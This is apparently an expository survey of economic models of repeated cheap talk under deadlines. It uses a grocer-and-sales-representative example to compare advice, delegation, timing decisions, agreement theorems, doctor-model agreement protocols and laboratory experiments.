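The threat to stop informing also requires the adviser to see what the decision-maker does. In *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026), the adviser observes neither the action nor the resulting payoff, so he cannot make this threat. The decision-maker instead checks the adviser by counting how often each message arrives. An adviser who says "brisk" too often reveals that he is misreporting. But the state in this model changes from period to period, as it does in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (2012), where the interaction has no end. A grocer who needs one fixed figure by five o'clock cannot use this check because he has no series of past reports to count.

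### When the decision-maker controls what the adviser learns

*Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov, 2015) considers an adviser who, unlike those discussed so far, does not know everything before the talk begins. The decision-maker chooses a series of tests, and only the adviser sees each result and reports it. The decision-maker then makes a single decision at the end. In Ivanov's example, a legislature sets the budget for a weapon whose value depends on the highest temperature at which it works. The army runs the tests and wants a larger budget than the legislature does.

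Each test shows whether the state is above a cut-off, and the cut-offs fall from one test to the next. With a bias of 3/14, Ivanov uses two tests. The temperatures range from 0 to 1.

1. The army tests the weapon at 6/7. If it reports that the weapon works, the budget is 13/14, whatever it reports later.
2. Otherwise it tests the weapon at 3/7. The budget is 9/14 if it reports a success and 3/14 if it reports a failure.

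If the weapon passes the first test, the army gains nothing by hiding the result, because 13/14 is the largest budget available. If the weapon fails, the army knows only that the limit is below 6/7. Claiming a success would get it a budget of 13/14, with an expected squared miss of 1/7. Admitting the failure leads to a second test and a better-fitting budget, which lowers the expected squared miss to 3/49. The army wants a larger budget than the weapon warrants but doesn't know the limit, so it wants the second test as much as the legislature does. If the weapon also fails that test, at 3/7, the army is indifferent between the two remaining budgets and tells the truth.

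The legislature's loss is about 1/75, or 0.0134. If the army had known the limit from the start, no conversation could have brought the loss below 0.056. The improvement comes from the army's ignorance, so the scheme would fail if the army could find the exact limit by running its own trials at other temperatures. Ivanov shows that the scheme still works if the army already knows whether the limit is above or below some particular level. In a companion paper, *Dynamic learning and strategic communication* (2016), he lets the next test depend on the last report. The decision-maker can then learn the exact state, but the scheme may fail if the adviser starts with this kind of private knowledge.

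A deadline limits the number of tests. The table shows the loss for a bias of 0.1, the grocer's bias in most of the earlier examples, using the best cut-offs that meet Ivanov's conditions.

| Number of tests | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0208 |
| 2 | 0.0093 |
| 3 | 0.0052 |
| 4 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.0016 |
| No limit | 0.0013 |

(Ivanov's own formula for the best cut-offs gives a loss of 0.0193 with two tests, but evenly spaced cut-offs also satisfy his conditions and do better. From four tests on, the formula agrees with the table.)

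A fully informed representative with this bias can't bring the loss below 0.0300, so even one test helps. But the grocer can get most of the benefit without a series of tests if she can arrange for the representative to see only which band of 20 crates the figure falls in. If he sees "20 to 40", he expects sales of 30 and wants an order of 40. She will order 30 if he reports that band and 50 if he reports the next one up. Both are 10 crates away from the order he wants, so he gains nothing by lying. One message then leaves a loss of 0.0033, the same as four separate tests. Ivanov credits the idea of keeping the adviser partly ignorant to Fischer and Stocken. With two minutes left, it would help the grocer far more than any number of extra rounds with someone who has seen all the figures.

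A series of tests does better than the bands only from the fifth test on, and Ivanov's calculation assumes that tests cost nothing and take no time. He notes that if each test has a cost, one test with several cut-offs may be better than several tests with one cut-off each. If high states are much more likely than low ones, it is also harder to get the adviser to report a low state, and at a bias of 3/14 the series of tests can become useless.

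Hurrying an adviser who is still learning may help. Frug (2014), in *Strategic Gradual Learning and Information Transmission*, finds that putting the adviser under "strategic pressure" can lead him to share more information and benefit both sides, even when nothing outside the conversation requires haste.

### Which decisions can be taken in steps

An early step helps to discipline an adviser only if he cares about it. Suppose the wholesaler lets the grocer cancel any order without charge until five o'clock, and the representative earns nothing on cancelled orders. The orders she cancels are then only more cheap talk, because neither side gains or loses anything until the final order. The limits for a single decision therefore still apply.

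Her prospects are much better if she can reverse early orders at little cost but their effect on him is permanent. For example, the wholesaler might take back unsold crates from the first two weekends at full price and let the representative keep his commission. This is roughly the last row of the table of conditions, where the decision-maker cares only about the final decision. Golosov and colleagues remark that their construction then works for any initial beliefs, with a bias of up to 1/16, and gives her the best possible outcome.

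Urgent purchases often come close to this. A health ministry that needs vaccine during an outbreak can place a small order today and a large one next week, and the manufacturer cares about both. A firm can take on a contractor for a trial month, or release a budget in instalments. Full revelation requires the early mistake to be small compared with the later decisions, as it is in these cases.

Sometimes the decision-maker can see the result of the first step before taking the second. A doctor who raises the dose of a drip can watch the patient's blood pressure and so depend less on the adviser, whatever his bias. Golosov and colleagues rule out such feedback only because it would make their problem trivial. Feedback is the best reason for someone in a hurry to begin with a small step, provided the result arrives before the deadline.

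Other urgent decisions can't be taken in steps. A surgeon can't amputate part of a leg and then consult the adviser again, and a family can sell its house only once. Officials can sometimes evacuate a town district by district, but if the dam may fail within the hour, everyone has to leave at once. For some of these decisions, the decision-maker can still choose when to act. *Incentive compatibility in sender-receiver stopping games* (2020) studies a decision-maker who can end the game in any period, on the advice of someone who knows more than she does about the present but nothing about the future. Because she acts only once, she can't use one action to reward him for what he will tell her before the next. If he hasn't yet learned the facts, she can still control what he finds out, as the legislature does with the weapon. Otherwise she has to rely on what she can learn by talking to him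 before she acts.

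## Talk longer, decide now, or hand over the decision

If other shops are buying while the grocer talks, every round leaves her with worse fruit. Each round of delay adds a loss of c, in the same units as her loss from a miss. A miss of one crate is a loss of 0.0001, and a miss of ten is a loss of 0.01. She should plan another round only if it reduces her expected loss from a miss by more than the expected loss from the delay.

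### What another round is worth

With a bias of 0.1, the first message reduces her loss from 0.0833 to 0.0308, so it is worth waiting for unless the delay hurts her as much as a miss of 23 crates. The second round reduces the loss by only another 0.0008, which is less than the loss from a three-crate miss. But the second round and its delay occur only if the representative says "20 or more" and the lottery result allows more talk, which happens 4 times in 9. A two-round plan therefore beats a one-round plan if c is below about 0.0019.

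At a bias of 1/4, the grocer has to judge the two rounds together, because she learns nothing from a single message. If she asked only whether the next round was worth its cost, she would never start. Two rounds together reduce her loss by 0.0136, even though the second takes place only about one time in twenty. The whole plan costs her about 1.05c on average, so it is worthwhile if c is below 0.013.

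These thresholds apply before the talk begins. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and she has planned for one message. Once the representative has said "brisk", another answer would reduce her remaining loss from 0.0408 to 0.0202, so she would wait for it at any cost c below 0.0206. If c is between 0.0019 and 0.0206, she does best to plan for one message but will be tempted to ask again. If the representative expects that, his first answer loses its value. A cost above 0.0206 would remove the temptation, and so would a deadline.

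It also matters who bears the loss from delay. Suppose there is time for two rounds, and the second lowers the representative's payoff by 0.04, as much as an order 20 crates away from the size he wants. They no longer need a lottery. He says whether the figure is below 20 and, if it isn't, whether it is below 40. A representative who sees 20 crates wants an order of 30. Saying "below 20" gets him an order of 10, which is 20 too few. Saying "20 or more" gets him exactly 30, but the second round lowers his payoff by the same amount. He is therefore indifferent at 20, as the scheme requires.

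The grocer's loss falls to 0.0193, well below the lower bound of 0.0300 for cheap talk. The bound doesn't apply because claiming high sales now takes longer, which hurts an adviser who is himself in a hurry and so makes his claim easier to believe. Even counting the loss from her own wait, the grocer does better than with one message if c is below 0.014.

The number of rounds needed to reach an answer also depends on the vocabulary. *Conversations* (2025) describes two impatient players who want the same thing and have words for single states but none for groups of states. To describe a group, they must talk for several periods, so delay can be a problem even for people with no reason to mislead each other.

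### Letting the adviser place the order

The grocer could also let the representative fill in the order himself. He would order b more than she can sell, so her loss would be b², however much that is. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a decision-maker does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

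For the grocer, this follows from the earlier formula for the loss after one message. An informative message divides the states into N ≥ 2 intervals. The error from their unequal lengths alone, b²(N²−1)/3, is at least b², the loss from handing over, so handing over beats every informative single message. If only babbling is possible, the loss is 1/12, and handing over is still better if b is below about 0.289. Handing over also beats the best mediator, whose loss is b(1 − b)/3, when b is below 1/4.

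She can improve on this by letting the adviser choose any action up to a limit. Goltsman and colleagues prove that for any bias b up to 1/2, the best binding rule, even among rules that use chance, sets the limit at 1 − b. With b = 0.1, the limit is 90 crates. If the figure is below 80, he orders ten too many. If it is higher, he orders 90, which is at most ten too many or too few. The loss is b² − 4b³/3.

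| Bias b | Decide alone | One message | Best talk known | Hand over | Hand over with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.057 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.070 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.079 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

The grocer should let her usual representative decide the order, even if she has all afternoon to talk. The order would typically be off by 10 crates, compared with 17 if she decided after the best possible conversation.

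A deadline therefore changes her choice only in a middle range of biases. The two-round scheme that Chen and colleagues analyse starts to beat an unlimited handover at a bias of about 0.27. From there to 0.289, she should talk if she has time for two rounds and hand over the decision if she doesn't. Between 0.289 and 1/√8, or about 0.354, she should talk if she has time and otherwise decide alone. At a bias of 0.3, the deadline leaves her worse off by 0.0041. The range might be wider if someone finds a better kind of conversation, but it can't extend below 1/4 or above 1/2. If she can limit his order, the range disappears, because the limited handover beats all talk at every bias below 1/2.

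All of this holds only if the handover is final. If the grocer sees the form at half past four, she can take off the ten extra crates, and his order becomes one more cheap-talk message. A late hour helps her here, because if he sends in the order at one minute to five, she has no time to change it.

The grocer might want at least the right to cancel. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. The grocer's case suggests why. A representative who sees that she can sell 4 crates wants to order 14, but she would rather have none than 14, so she would cancel. He does better to order 20, as if he had seen that she could sell 10. She can then no longer infer from an order for 20 that she can sell 10, and she may start cancelling those orders too. Dessein also identifies cases in which she should give the decision to an intermediary.

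The advantage of a handover depends on having many possible actions. *Accept or Reject* considers an adviser who recommends for or against a project. It finds that when the decision-maker has no information of her own, informative advice leads to the same outcome as a handover. Suppose the grocer can take only one standard load, which is profitable if the state is above 0.5, and the representative wants her to take it whenever the state is above 0.4. He says "take it" in exactly those cases. The average state is 0.7 when he says "take it", so she does, and 0.2 when he says "don't", so she doesn't. He gets his way every time with a single message, even though she makes the decision. For an urgent yes-or-no question of this kind, she loses nothing by keeping the final say.

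### Where a handover goes wrong

The comparison assumes that the grocer knows the representative's bias. Suppose instead that four representatives in five want five crates too many and the fifth wants sixty too many, and she can't tell which kind she has. The average bias is 16 crates. If she knew that her representative's bias was exactly 16, her expected loss from handing over the decision would be 0.0256. With the uncertainty it is 0.074, almost as much as if she decided alone, because the loss depends on the average of the squared bias, and most of that average comes from the representatives who want sixty crates too many.

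The best limit here is 73 crates, which greatly reduces the loss, to 0.032. It is below a hundred by the square root of the average squared bias, about 27 crates. A grocer who isn't sure about her representative should therefore set the limit for the worst one she might plausibly have, weighted by how likely he is. If she keeps the decision and understands her situation correctly, her expected loss can never exceed 0.0833, but there is no such ceiling if she hands over the decision without a limit.

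She might also try him out on a small order first. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies repeated advice when the decision-maker knows how far her interests differ from the adviser's, but the adviser doesn't. If the possible conflict is large, the stakes in the model start low and grow. This result is suggestive for the grocer, but she would need a model in which the decision-maker is the one who doesn't know how far their interests differ.

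Squared losses also understate harm that she can't undo. Suppose the shop would go bankrupt if she ordered more than 20 crates too many. With a bias of 0.1, this happens 30 per cent of the time if she decides alone, 15 per cent after one message and 14 per cent under the two-round scheme. It never happens if she hands over the order, because he always orders exactly ten too many. But if six crates too many were enough to bankrupt the shop, handing over the order would bankrupt it every time, even though the average squared loss would be the same. She therefore has a strong reason to hand over the order if she knows his bias is within the safety margin, and a strong reason not to, or at least to set a tight limit, if she doesn't know his bias.

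Finally, the grocer may know things that the representative doesn't. For example, the school across the road may be planning a fair that will change her sales by some amount w from the figure he has seen. If she keeps the decision, she adds w to her estimate. If he places the order, he leaves w out, and her loss rises from b² to b² plus the variance of w. With b = 0.1, the best conversation beats an unlimited handover once w typically exceeds 14 crates.

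She could tell him about the fair before he orders. But she knows he will add ten crates, so she has a reason to understate the fair's effect, and he has a reason to distrust what she says. Her report then has the same problem as his, and a short deadline leaves little time for either report.

She can hand over only some of the decisions. In *Strategic control and strategic communication*, Alonso (2009) studies a decision-maker who controls several activities. Sharing control with the adviser can always get her more informative advice if the activities complement each other, but it always makes his advice worse if they are substitutes. The grocer might let the representative decide how much cream to deliver with the strawberries, but she shouldn't let him set the order for raspberries if her customers buy one fruit or the other.

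### Deciding when to act

So far the adviser and the decision-maker have disagreed about how much to order. If they disagree about when to act, continued talk can be far more valuable. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, find that its value depends on whether the adviser wants to act later or earlier than the decision-maker does.

In the main model, a firm holds an option to invest. The payoff depends on a public quantity that changes over time, such as the price of oil, and on a fact that only the adviser knows, such as how much oil a well contains. The adviser can recommend investing at any moment, and the firm can't promise in advance to follow the recommendation. A simpler example with squared losses gives neat answers in months.

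Suppose the best time to close a factory is between 12 and 24 months from now, with every date equally likely. The factory's manager knows the best date but would like to close a month and a half later. If headquarters has to fix the date today, after one message from him, he can credibly say only whether the best date falls before or after month 15. Headquarters closes the factory after 13.5 or 19.5 months. (Grenadier and colleagues attach these intervals to the manager who wants to act early, and the mirror image to this one. The indifference condition requires the opposite, but the loss is the same in both cases.)

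Now suppose headquarters leaves the date open and keeps asking the manager. He says "not yet" until six weeks after the best date, and then he says "now". Headquarters then realises it should have closed the factory six weeks ago. It can't go back, and any further delay would make things worse, so it closes the factory at once. The manager gets the date he wants, so he has no reason to lie.

Headquarters is also willing to wait for him until month 22.5. If he has still said nothing by then, the best date must lie between months 21 and 24. The average of these is 22.5, so headquarters closes the factory at that point. The result is exactly the same as under the handover with a limit, although nobody has handed anything over or made a binding promise.

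A manager who wants to launch a product six weeks too early can't do the same. If he says "now" at the moment he prefers, headquarters infers that the best date is six weeks away and waits. He would then say "now" even earlier, and his advice loses its precision. In the main model, if the hidden fact can be arbitrarily unfavourable, Grenadier and colleagues find that continued talk with such an adviser achieves no more than a single message at the start. (They consider only equilibria in which the two sides behave in the same way whenever they face the same situation on a different scale.)

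The table gives the typical miss in months. The figure for continued talk with a manager who wants to act early is based on the assumption that this result also holds in the simple example.

| | Manager wants to act late | Manager wants to act early |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters decides alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One message today | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Talk until the decision | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Hand over outright | 1.5 | 1.5 |
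| Hand over with a limit | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Headquarters therefore has no reason to hand over the decision to a manager who wants to launch too late. If the manager wants to launch too early, headquarters should forbid a launch before month 13.5 and let him choose any date from then on.

In the first case, having to announce the closing date today raises headquarters' typical miss from 1.4 months to 2.3. Keeping the date open does no extra harm, because the rounds of talk fill time that would pass anyway. But in the grocer's case, each round delays a decision she could have made at once.

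Grenadier and colleagues also let the decision-maker discover the hidden fact on her own at a random time. An adviser who prefers delay then speaks up sooner, since he may lose his influence if he waits for his preferred date. An unreliable telephone line might have a similar effect. If the line fails while the manager is still saying "not yet", headquarters has to guess when to act, and may choose a date much later than he wants.

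An adviser whose preferred delay is too long has no influence. In the factory example, if the manager wanted to wait six months beyond the best date, headquarters would do just as well to close after 18 months without listening to him. Squared losses may also make the reluctant adviser look safer than he is. If an engineer who dislikes false alarms says that the town below a dam must leave, the mayor has good reason to believe him. But his warning comes later than it should, and the dam may fail before people can leave.

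### Advisers who can run tests

An adviser who can produce evidence doesn't depend on being believed, but he can still choose when to produce it. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) analyses a model in which neither side knows the hidden fact at first. The adviser designs tests and has to disclose the results. One application is a drug company whose product the US Food and Drug Administration may withdraw from the market. The company wants stronger evidence of harm before a recall than the regulator does.

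Suppose, for example, that the regulator thinks a drug is dangerous with probability 0.6. A recall is worth 1 if the drug is dangerous and −1 if it is safe, so the regulator would recall it now, for an expected gain of 0.2. The company runs a weak test, which detects a third of dangerous drugs and never gives a false alarm. With probability 0.2, the test proves that the drug is dangerous, and the regulator recalls it. Otherwise, the probability of danger falls to 0.5, and the regulator is just willing to wait.

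The company has reduced the chance of an immediate recall from 1 to 0.2. The regulator expects a gain of 0.2, the same as without the test, even though the test provided accurate but limited information. Orlov and colleagues call this pipetting, because the company releases information in drops, just enough each time to prevent a recall.

The company would do better still if it could promise a full test later, since the regulator would wait for that. Without a binding commitment, the regulator will believe the promise only if the two sides disagree little enough that the company will want to reveal the truth when the time comes. The regulator gains from the information only in that case. Orlov and colleagues suggest that this is one reason for drug companies to hire outside contractors, who will run the trials even if the company changes its mind. They predict that contractors' trials are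 more informative than a company's own but come much later.

*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) reaches a different conclusion about promises. An adviser who never dislikes delay can achieve everything without commitment that they could achieve with it, though just recommending that the decision-maker wait may not be enough. The conclusions may differ partly because Orlov and colleagues focus on strategies that depend only on the current situation, which excludes rewards and punishments for past behaviour.

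When the adviser wants to act early, tests produce the opposite result from cheap talk. Suppose a product manager wants to launch soon and can commission market studies. When headquarters is almost ready to launch, he is tempted to release just enough information to persuade it. Headquarters expects this and waits for the information, which gives him a reason to release it sooner. In the equilibrium that Orlov and colleagues describe, he commissions and reveals everything at once. He can end up worse off than if he couldn't run studies. A decision-maker whose adviser is pressing her to hurry should therefore ask him for a test whose result he can't hide, because his opinion about the right moment is much less useful.

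That advice is less reliable when she faces a deadline. Orlov and colleagues deliberately leave deadlines out of their model so that an approaching deadline doesn't affect behaviour. They mention a model by Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier that includes one, in which the decision-maker becomes more willing to act as time runs out. The adviser may therefore do better to wait to present his evidence until she is easier to persuade.

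## How many exchanges honest parties need

Suppose the representative no longer works on commission and just wants the grocer to order what she can sell. If he alone has information, he can tell her the figure in one message, and she will believe him. Honest parties need more rounds only if each knows something the other doesn't. Even then, one message would be enough if the adviser could pass on all his facts to the person who decides. Conversations take longer when people have too many facts to list, or can't put them into words, and so exchange conclusions instead. For example, a doctor may notice how a patient reacts to touch, while a computer model may have learned from more patients than she will ever see.

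### Why honest estimates converge

Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 concerns two people who start with the same probabilities for everything, learn different facts and update correctly. If their estimates of some probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. In every one of them, the first person would estimate p, so the probability over all of them is an average of estimates that all equal p, which is p. By the same argument, this probability equals the second person's estimate q, so p = q.

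*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how two people can reach agreement by announcing their estimates in turn, each updating on what the other has said. If each person's private information has only finitely many possible values, they agree after finitely many announcements.

Suppose a farm picked a load of strawberries on one of the first nine days of June, all equally likely, and fruit from days 3 and 4 carries a mould. The representative knows which crew picked the load, which tells him whether it was on days 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The grocer can tell from the boxes whether it was on days 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The true day is day 1. They take turns to announce the probability of mould:

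1. The representative says 1/3, because one of his three days is bad.
2. The grocer says 1/2, because two of her four days are bad.
3. The representative already knew that the day was one of the first three, so he says 1/3 again.
4. The grocer now says 1/3 too. If the day had been day 4, her answer would have told him so, and he would have said that mould was certain. She can therefore rule out day 4.

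His second answer repeats his first but tells her something new. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such a stalemate can last for any number of steps, with both sides repeating the same conflicting estimates until they suddenly agree. An observer can't easily tell whether they are moving toward agreement. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite sequence of alternating opinions could have come from two rational people.

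The two can also agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose there are two gates, and a delivery will succeed only if the driver and the warehouse have chosen the same one. The representative knows the driver's gate and the grocer knows the warehouse's. Both put the chance of success at 50 per cent, so they agree at once, although either could settle the question by telling the other which gate was chosen.

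### What each estimate adds

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) analyses a type of problem in which we can calculate the value of each announcement. In a version with three clues, the grocer and the representative estimate the probability that a standard load will sell out, starting at 50 per cent.

- The first clue moves the probability up or down by 20 points.
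- The second moves it by 15 points, in either the same direction as the first move or the opposite one.
- The third moves it by 10 points, in either the same direction as the second move or the opposite one.

Each clue is equally likely to go either way. The representative has the first and third clues, and the grocer has the second. The representative can't use the third clue until he knows which way the second one moved the probability.

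Suppose the clues are "up", "opposite" and "same". The representative announces 70 per cent. The grocer infers that the first move was up and announces 55. The representative infers that the second move was down, so the third was down too, and announces 45. The grocer has nothing to add and agrees.

| Estimates announced | Latest estimate in this case | Average excess error | How often she predicts correctly |
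|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0725 | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 0.0325 | 70% |
| 2 | 55% | 0.0100 | 70% |
| 3 | 45% | 0 | 72.5% |

The excess error is the expected squared error beyond what would remain if the grocer and the representative had shared all their clues. Each announcement reduces the excess error by the square of the move it adds. The last column shows how often the grocer would be right if she had to predict whether the load will sell out. The second estimate doesn't improve her prediction, because a move of 15 points can't reverse one of 20. But the representative couldn't give her the third estimate without it.

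If they exchange only recommendations, he says "take the load" and she says the same whichever way her clue points, so he learns nothing from her answer. Shi and colleagues show that the conversation then never reveals more than the first clue. With these three clues, it ends in the wrong decision a quarter of the time, including in the case above.

### A limit that doesn't depend on how much they know

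Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, started from the conjecture that honest people disagree because reaching agreement would take too long. He proved instead that the number of messages has a fairly modest limit. If two people with the same initial beliefs take turns to announce their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, they come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

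1/(δε²)

messages, where each announcement counts as one message. The limit is the same whether each of them has read one page or a whole library.

To see why, suppose one person announces an estimate e and the other, after taking it into account, arrives at e′. The second estimate uses everything that the first one conveyed, so its expected squared error is lower by exactly the average of (e′ − e)². If the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability δ, this reduction is more than δε². The error can't fall below zero, so there can be only so many such reductions. (Aaronson allows for a total reduction of 1. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so a quarter of his number is enough.)

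The limit is still large for anyone in a hurry. To come within 0.1 with a probability of 90 per cent, the formula gives a limit of 1,000 messages, or 250 with the tighter count. Most conversations may need far fewer, as the grocer's did, but Aaronson constructs cases in which announcing estimates in turn takes almost 1/ε² messages. Each party need only say whether their estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with that of a listener who has heard only the conversation, but the guaranteed limit is then a few thousand times 1/(δε²).

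The theorem also limits how common long stalemates can be. A disagreement of more than 20 points that lasts for 1,000 messages can occur in at most 2.5 per cent of cases.

Honest parties who have to stop early keep the accuracy they have gained, because each new estimate is on average at least as accurate as the one before. But in strategic talk, even a small risk of a cut-off can make the first answer worthless by changing what the adviser is willing to say, as in Amitai's five-state example.

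The gains from honest talk may come unevenly, however. If the three clues moved the probability by 2, 1 and 40 points, the first two estimates would both be within 3 points of 50 per cent. Two people who stopped after the second because they nearly agreed would miss almost all the benefit. Aaronson warns that the parties can nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply.

His theorem is about agreement, and he explicitly sets aside whether the parties are right. In one of his examples, announcing estimates in turn would take a great many messages, while a different method brings the parties close with only two short ones. That method passes on noisy versions of only a few clues, so they agree sooner but know less. With a deadline, the grocer should care more about how much each message improves her estimate than about how soon the two of them agree.

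### A doctor and a model

The two people in Aaronson's model reason far better than real people do. If one of them thinks an event has a 90 per cent chance and says so to the other, who has just said 5 per cent, she should expect the other's new estimate to be 90 per cent on average. Each also has to know what the other might have seen. Aaronson gives a way to approximate the calculations, but the time it takes grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶.

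Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace perfect reasoning with a condition that we can check against past records. In their main example, a doctor consults a predictive model about one patient after another. For each patient, the conversation goes as follows:

1. The model announces an estimate, such as the probability that the patient will respond to a drug.
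2. The doctor replies with her own estimate.
3. They continue in turn until two successive estimates differ by less than ε.
4. Both find out what happened to the patient before they discuss the next one.

Each announcement counts as a round. Under a condition called conversation calibration, when the doctor said 40 per cent in round 2 and the model replied with 60 per cent in round 3, on average 60 per cent of those patients should respond to the drug. The same must hold for every other pair of successive estimates, whether the doctor or the model is replying. Perfect reasoners with correct initial beliefs satisfy this condition, but a party can also satisfy it without knowing where the other's estimates come from.

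If both sides satisfy the condition closely enough over a long series of patients, all but a share δ of the conversations reach agreement within 2/(δε²) rounds. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 2,000 rounds. If the two sides exchange only recommended treatments, the limit is 1/(δε) + 1, or 101 rounds, where ε is now the loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, that each side would accept in taking the other's recommendation. Exchanging only recommendations isn't necessarily better, though. In the example with three clues, it led the grocer and the representative to agree sooner, but on the wrong decision.

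If the talk has to stop early, the doctor keeps the improvement made so far, on average over many patients. Collina and colleagues show that each round reduces the average squared error by about ε² times the share of conversations that continue beyond it. Suppose all conversations must stop after round k, and at least a share δ of them would have continued. The average error is then lower than that of the model's first estimate by at least about (k − 1)δε², and lower than that of the doctor's first estimate by at least about (k − 2)δε². (Their theorem has k in both places, but this can't be right for k = 2, since the doctor's first estimate would have to be more accurate than itself.)

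With ε and δ at 0.1, ten rounds guarantee a reduction of only 0.009 in squared error from the model's first estimate. If that estimate's squared error was 0.16, a typical miss of 40 points, the guaranteed reduction brings the typical miss down to about 39. The actual improvement may be much larger, since it depends on how far the estimates move.

The guarantee is also weak for a particular patient or a new system. It concerns averages, and it applies to a single conversation only if both sides are perfect reasoners with the same correct initial beliefs. Without such assumptions, the number of patients needed to reach the stated limits grows like 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when δ and ε are both 0.1, before including the constant. This is the worst case, and an ordinary series of patients might require far fewer.

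An algorithm can ensure that the model satisfies its half of the condition whatever the doctor does, but it can't ensure that the doctor satisfies the other half. In the simplest version, the model uses the patient's data only for its first estimate. It bases each later estimate on the outcomes of past patients for whom the doctor gave a similar estimate at the same stage. These later estimates are on average at least about as accurate as the doctor's most recent one, but they may be less accurate than the model's first. If the doctor's estimates were pure noise, the model's second estimate would be roughly the average for all patients, and it would have been better to stop after the first.

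### When to stop

Later papers therefore focus more on whether the parties pool their information. In *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), the conversation continues for a fixed number of rounds and no longer stops at the first agreement.

In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which both sides immediately agree on which action seems best but do very badly. If the best possible conversation takes ten bits, the agreed action may be worth only about 0.03 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Reaching what Bedaywi and colleagues call lasting agreement, which further talk of the same kind would never change, can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of things each side might have observed. This is much longer than the parties would need to describe their observations in full.

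Bedaywi and colleagues also give an algorithm that, if a short and useful conversation exists, can find one that does almost as well. The length of the conversation it finds doesn't depend on the number of possible observations, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the shortest useful conversation. The algorithm needs a full description of the problem, including how likely each pair of observations is, so a hospital would have to work out the conversation before the emergency.

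*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) lets the user set rules for the collaboration. An algorithm then adjusts the sets of possible answers the AI offers so that the rules hold over a series of conversations. The guarantees apply to a finite number of conversations, but they too concern the series as a whole rather than each conversation.

All these results require estimates that the other side can interpret. Shi and colleagues consider a speaker who is overconfident or leans toward whatever the other party has just said. In their model, a listener can undo both distortions by learning from past conversations how often each outcome followed each pair of successive estimates. When they tested language models on a shared maze, the models' stated probabilities were of little use until the researchers corrected them this way.

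## Laboratory experiments on repeated talk and time pressure

The theory assumes that the adviser calculates perfectly and doesn't mind lying. Real people may miscalculate or dislike lying, so economists have paid volunteers to play the adviser and the decision-maker. Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, pioneered direct tests of the one-message model. The adviser saw a number from 1 to 4 and sent a message, and the decision-maker then chose a number from 1 to 4. As Crawford and Sobel predict, messages became less informative as the two sides' interests diverged. The chosen number also matched the true one less often, though the difference between neighbouring levels of conflict was weak.

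With only four numbers, it is hard to tell which equilibrium people are playing. A decision-maker who learns nothing is equally happy with 2 and 3. If she breaks the tie by following the adviser's message, half the time she does exactly what a trusting person would do. Cai and Wang (2003) therefore used five states and nine actions in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, an early version of their 2006 article. In the grocer's terms, sales are 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 crates, she can order any multiple of ten up to 90, and the representative wants 5, 12, 20 or 40 crates too many.

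The main sessions had 92 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each played 20 to 31 games, with one message per game. No two people met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner. Both sides knew the bias and saw the true number after each game.

### What one message reveals

Cai and Wang report correlations between states, messages and actions. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line rule can predict from the other, so we can use it to compare the information in the messages with how the decision-makers used it.

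| Bias (crates) | Theory: variation removed by the best single message | Variation the actual messages could remove | Variation reflected in the actual orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 84% | 77% |
| 12 | 75% | 80% | 69% |
| 20 | 50% | 54% | 38% |
| 40 | 0% | 15% | 4% |

Except at the smallest bias, advisers revealed more than the theory allows, which Cai and Wang call overcommunication. Their comparison overstates the excess. At a bias of 20 crates, for example, they compare an actual correlation of 0.73 between states and messages with a predicted 0.50. The prediction is low because the adviser in their equilibrium picks his message at random from a group of numbers, and a decision-maker who knows his code can ignore that randomness. With this correction, the excess is only four or five percentage points at the two middle biases. It is larger at 40 crates, where messages should be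 worthless in theory.

At that bias, advisers who said "50" had most often seen 10. An adviser who saw 10 would say "50" if he simply named the order he wanted. The true figure averaged 32.5 crates when advisers said "50". A decision-maker who understood this would have ordered 30 and earned about 80 points on average, compared with 70 for ordering 50.

Few decision-makers read the messages so well. At a bias of 40 crates, decision-makers averaged 65.8 points, but they could have earned 71.6 by ignoring every message and always ordering 50. Their trust benefited the advisers, who earned 36.9 points, 7.4 more than the theory predicts.

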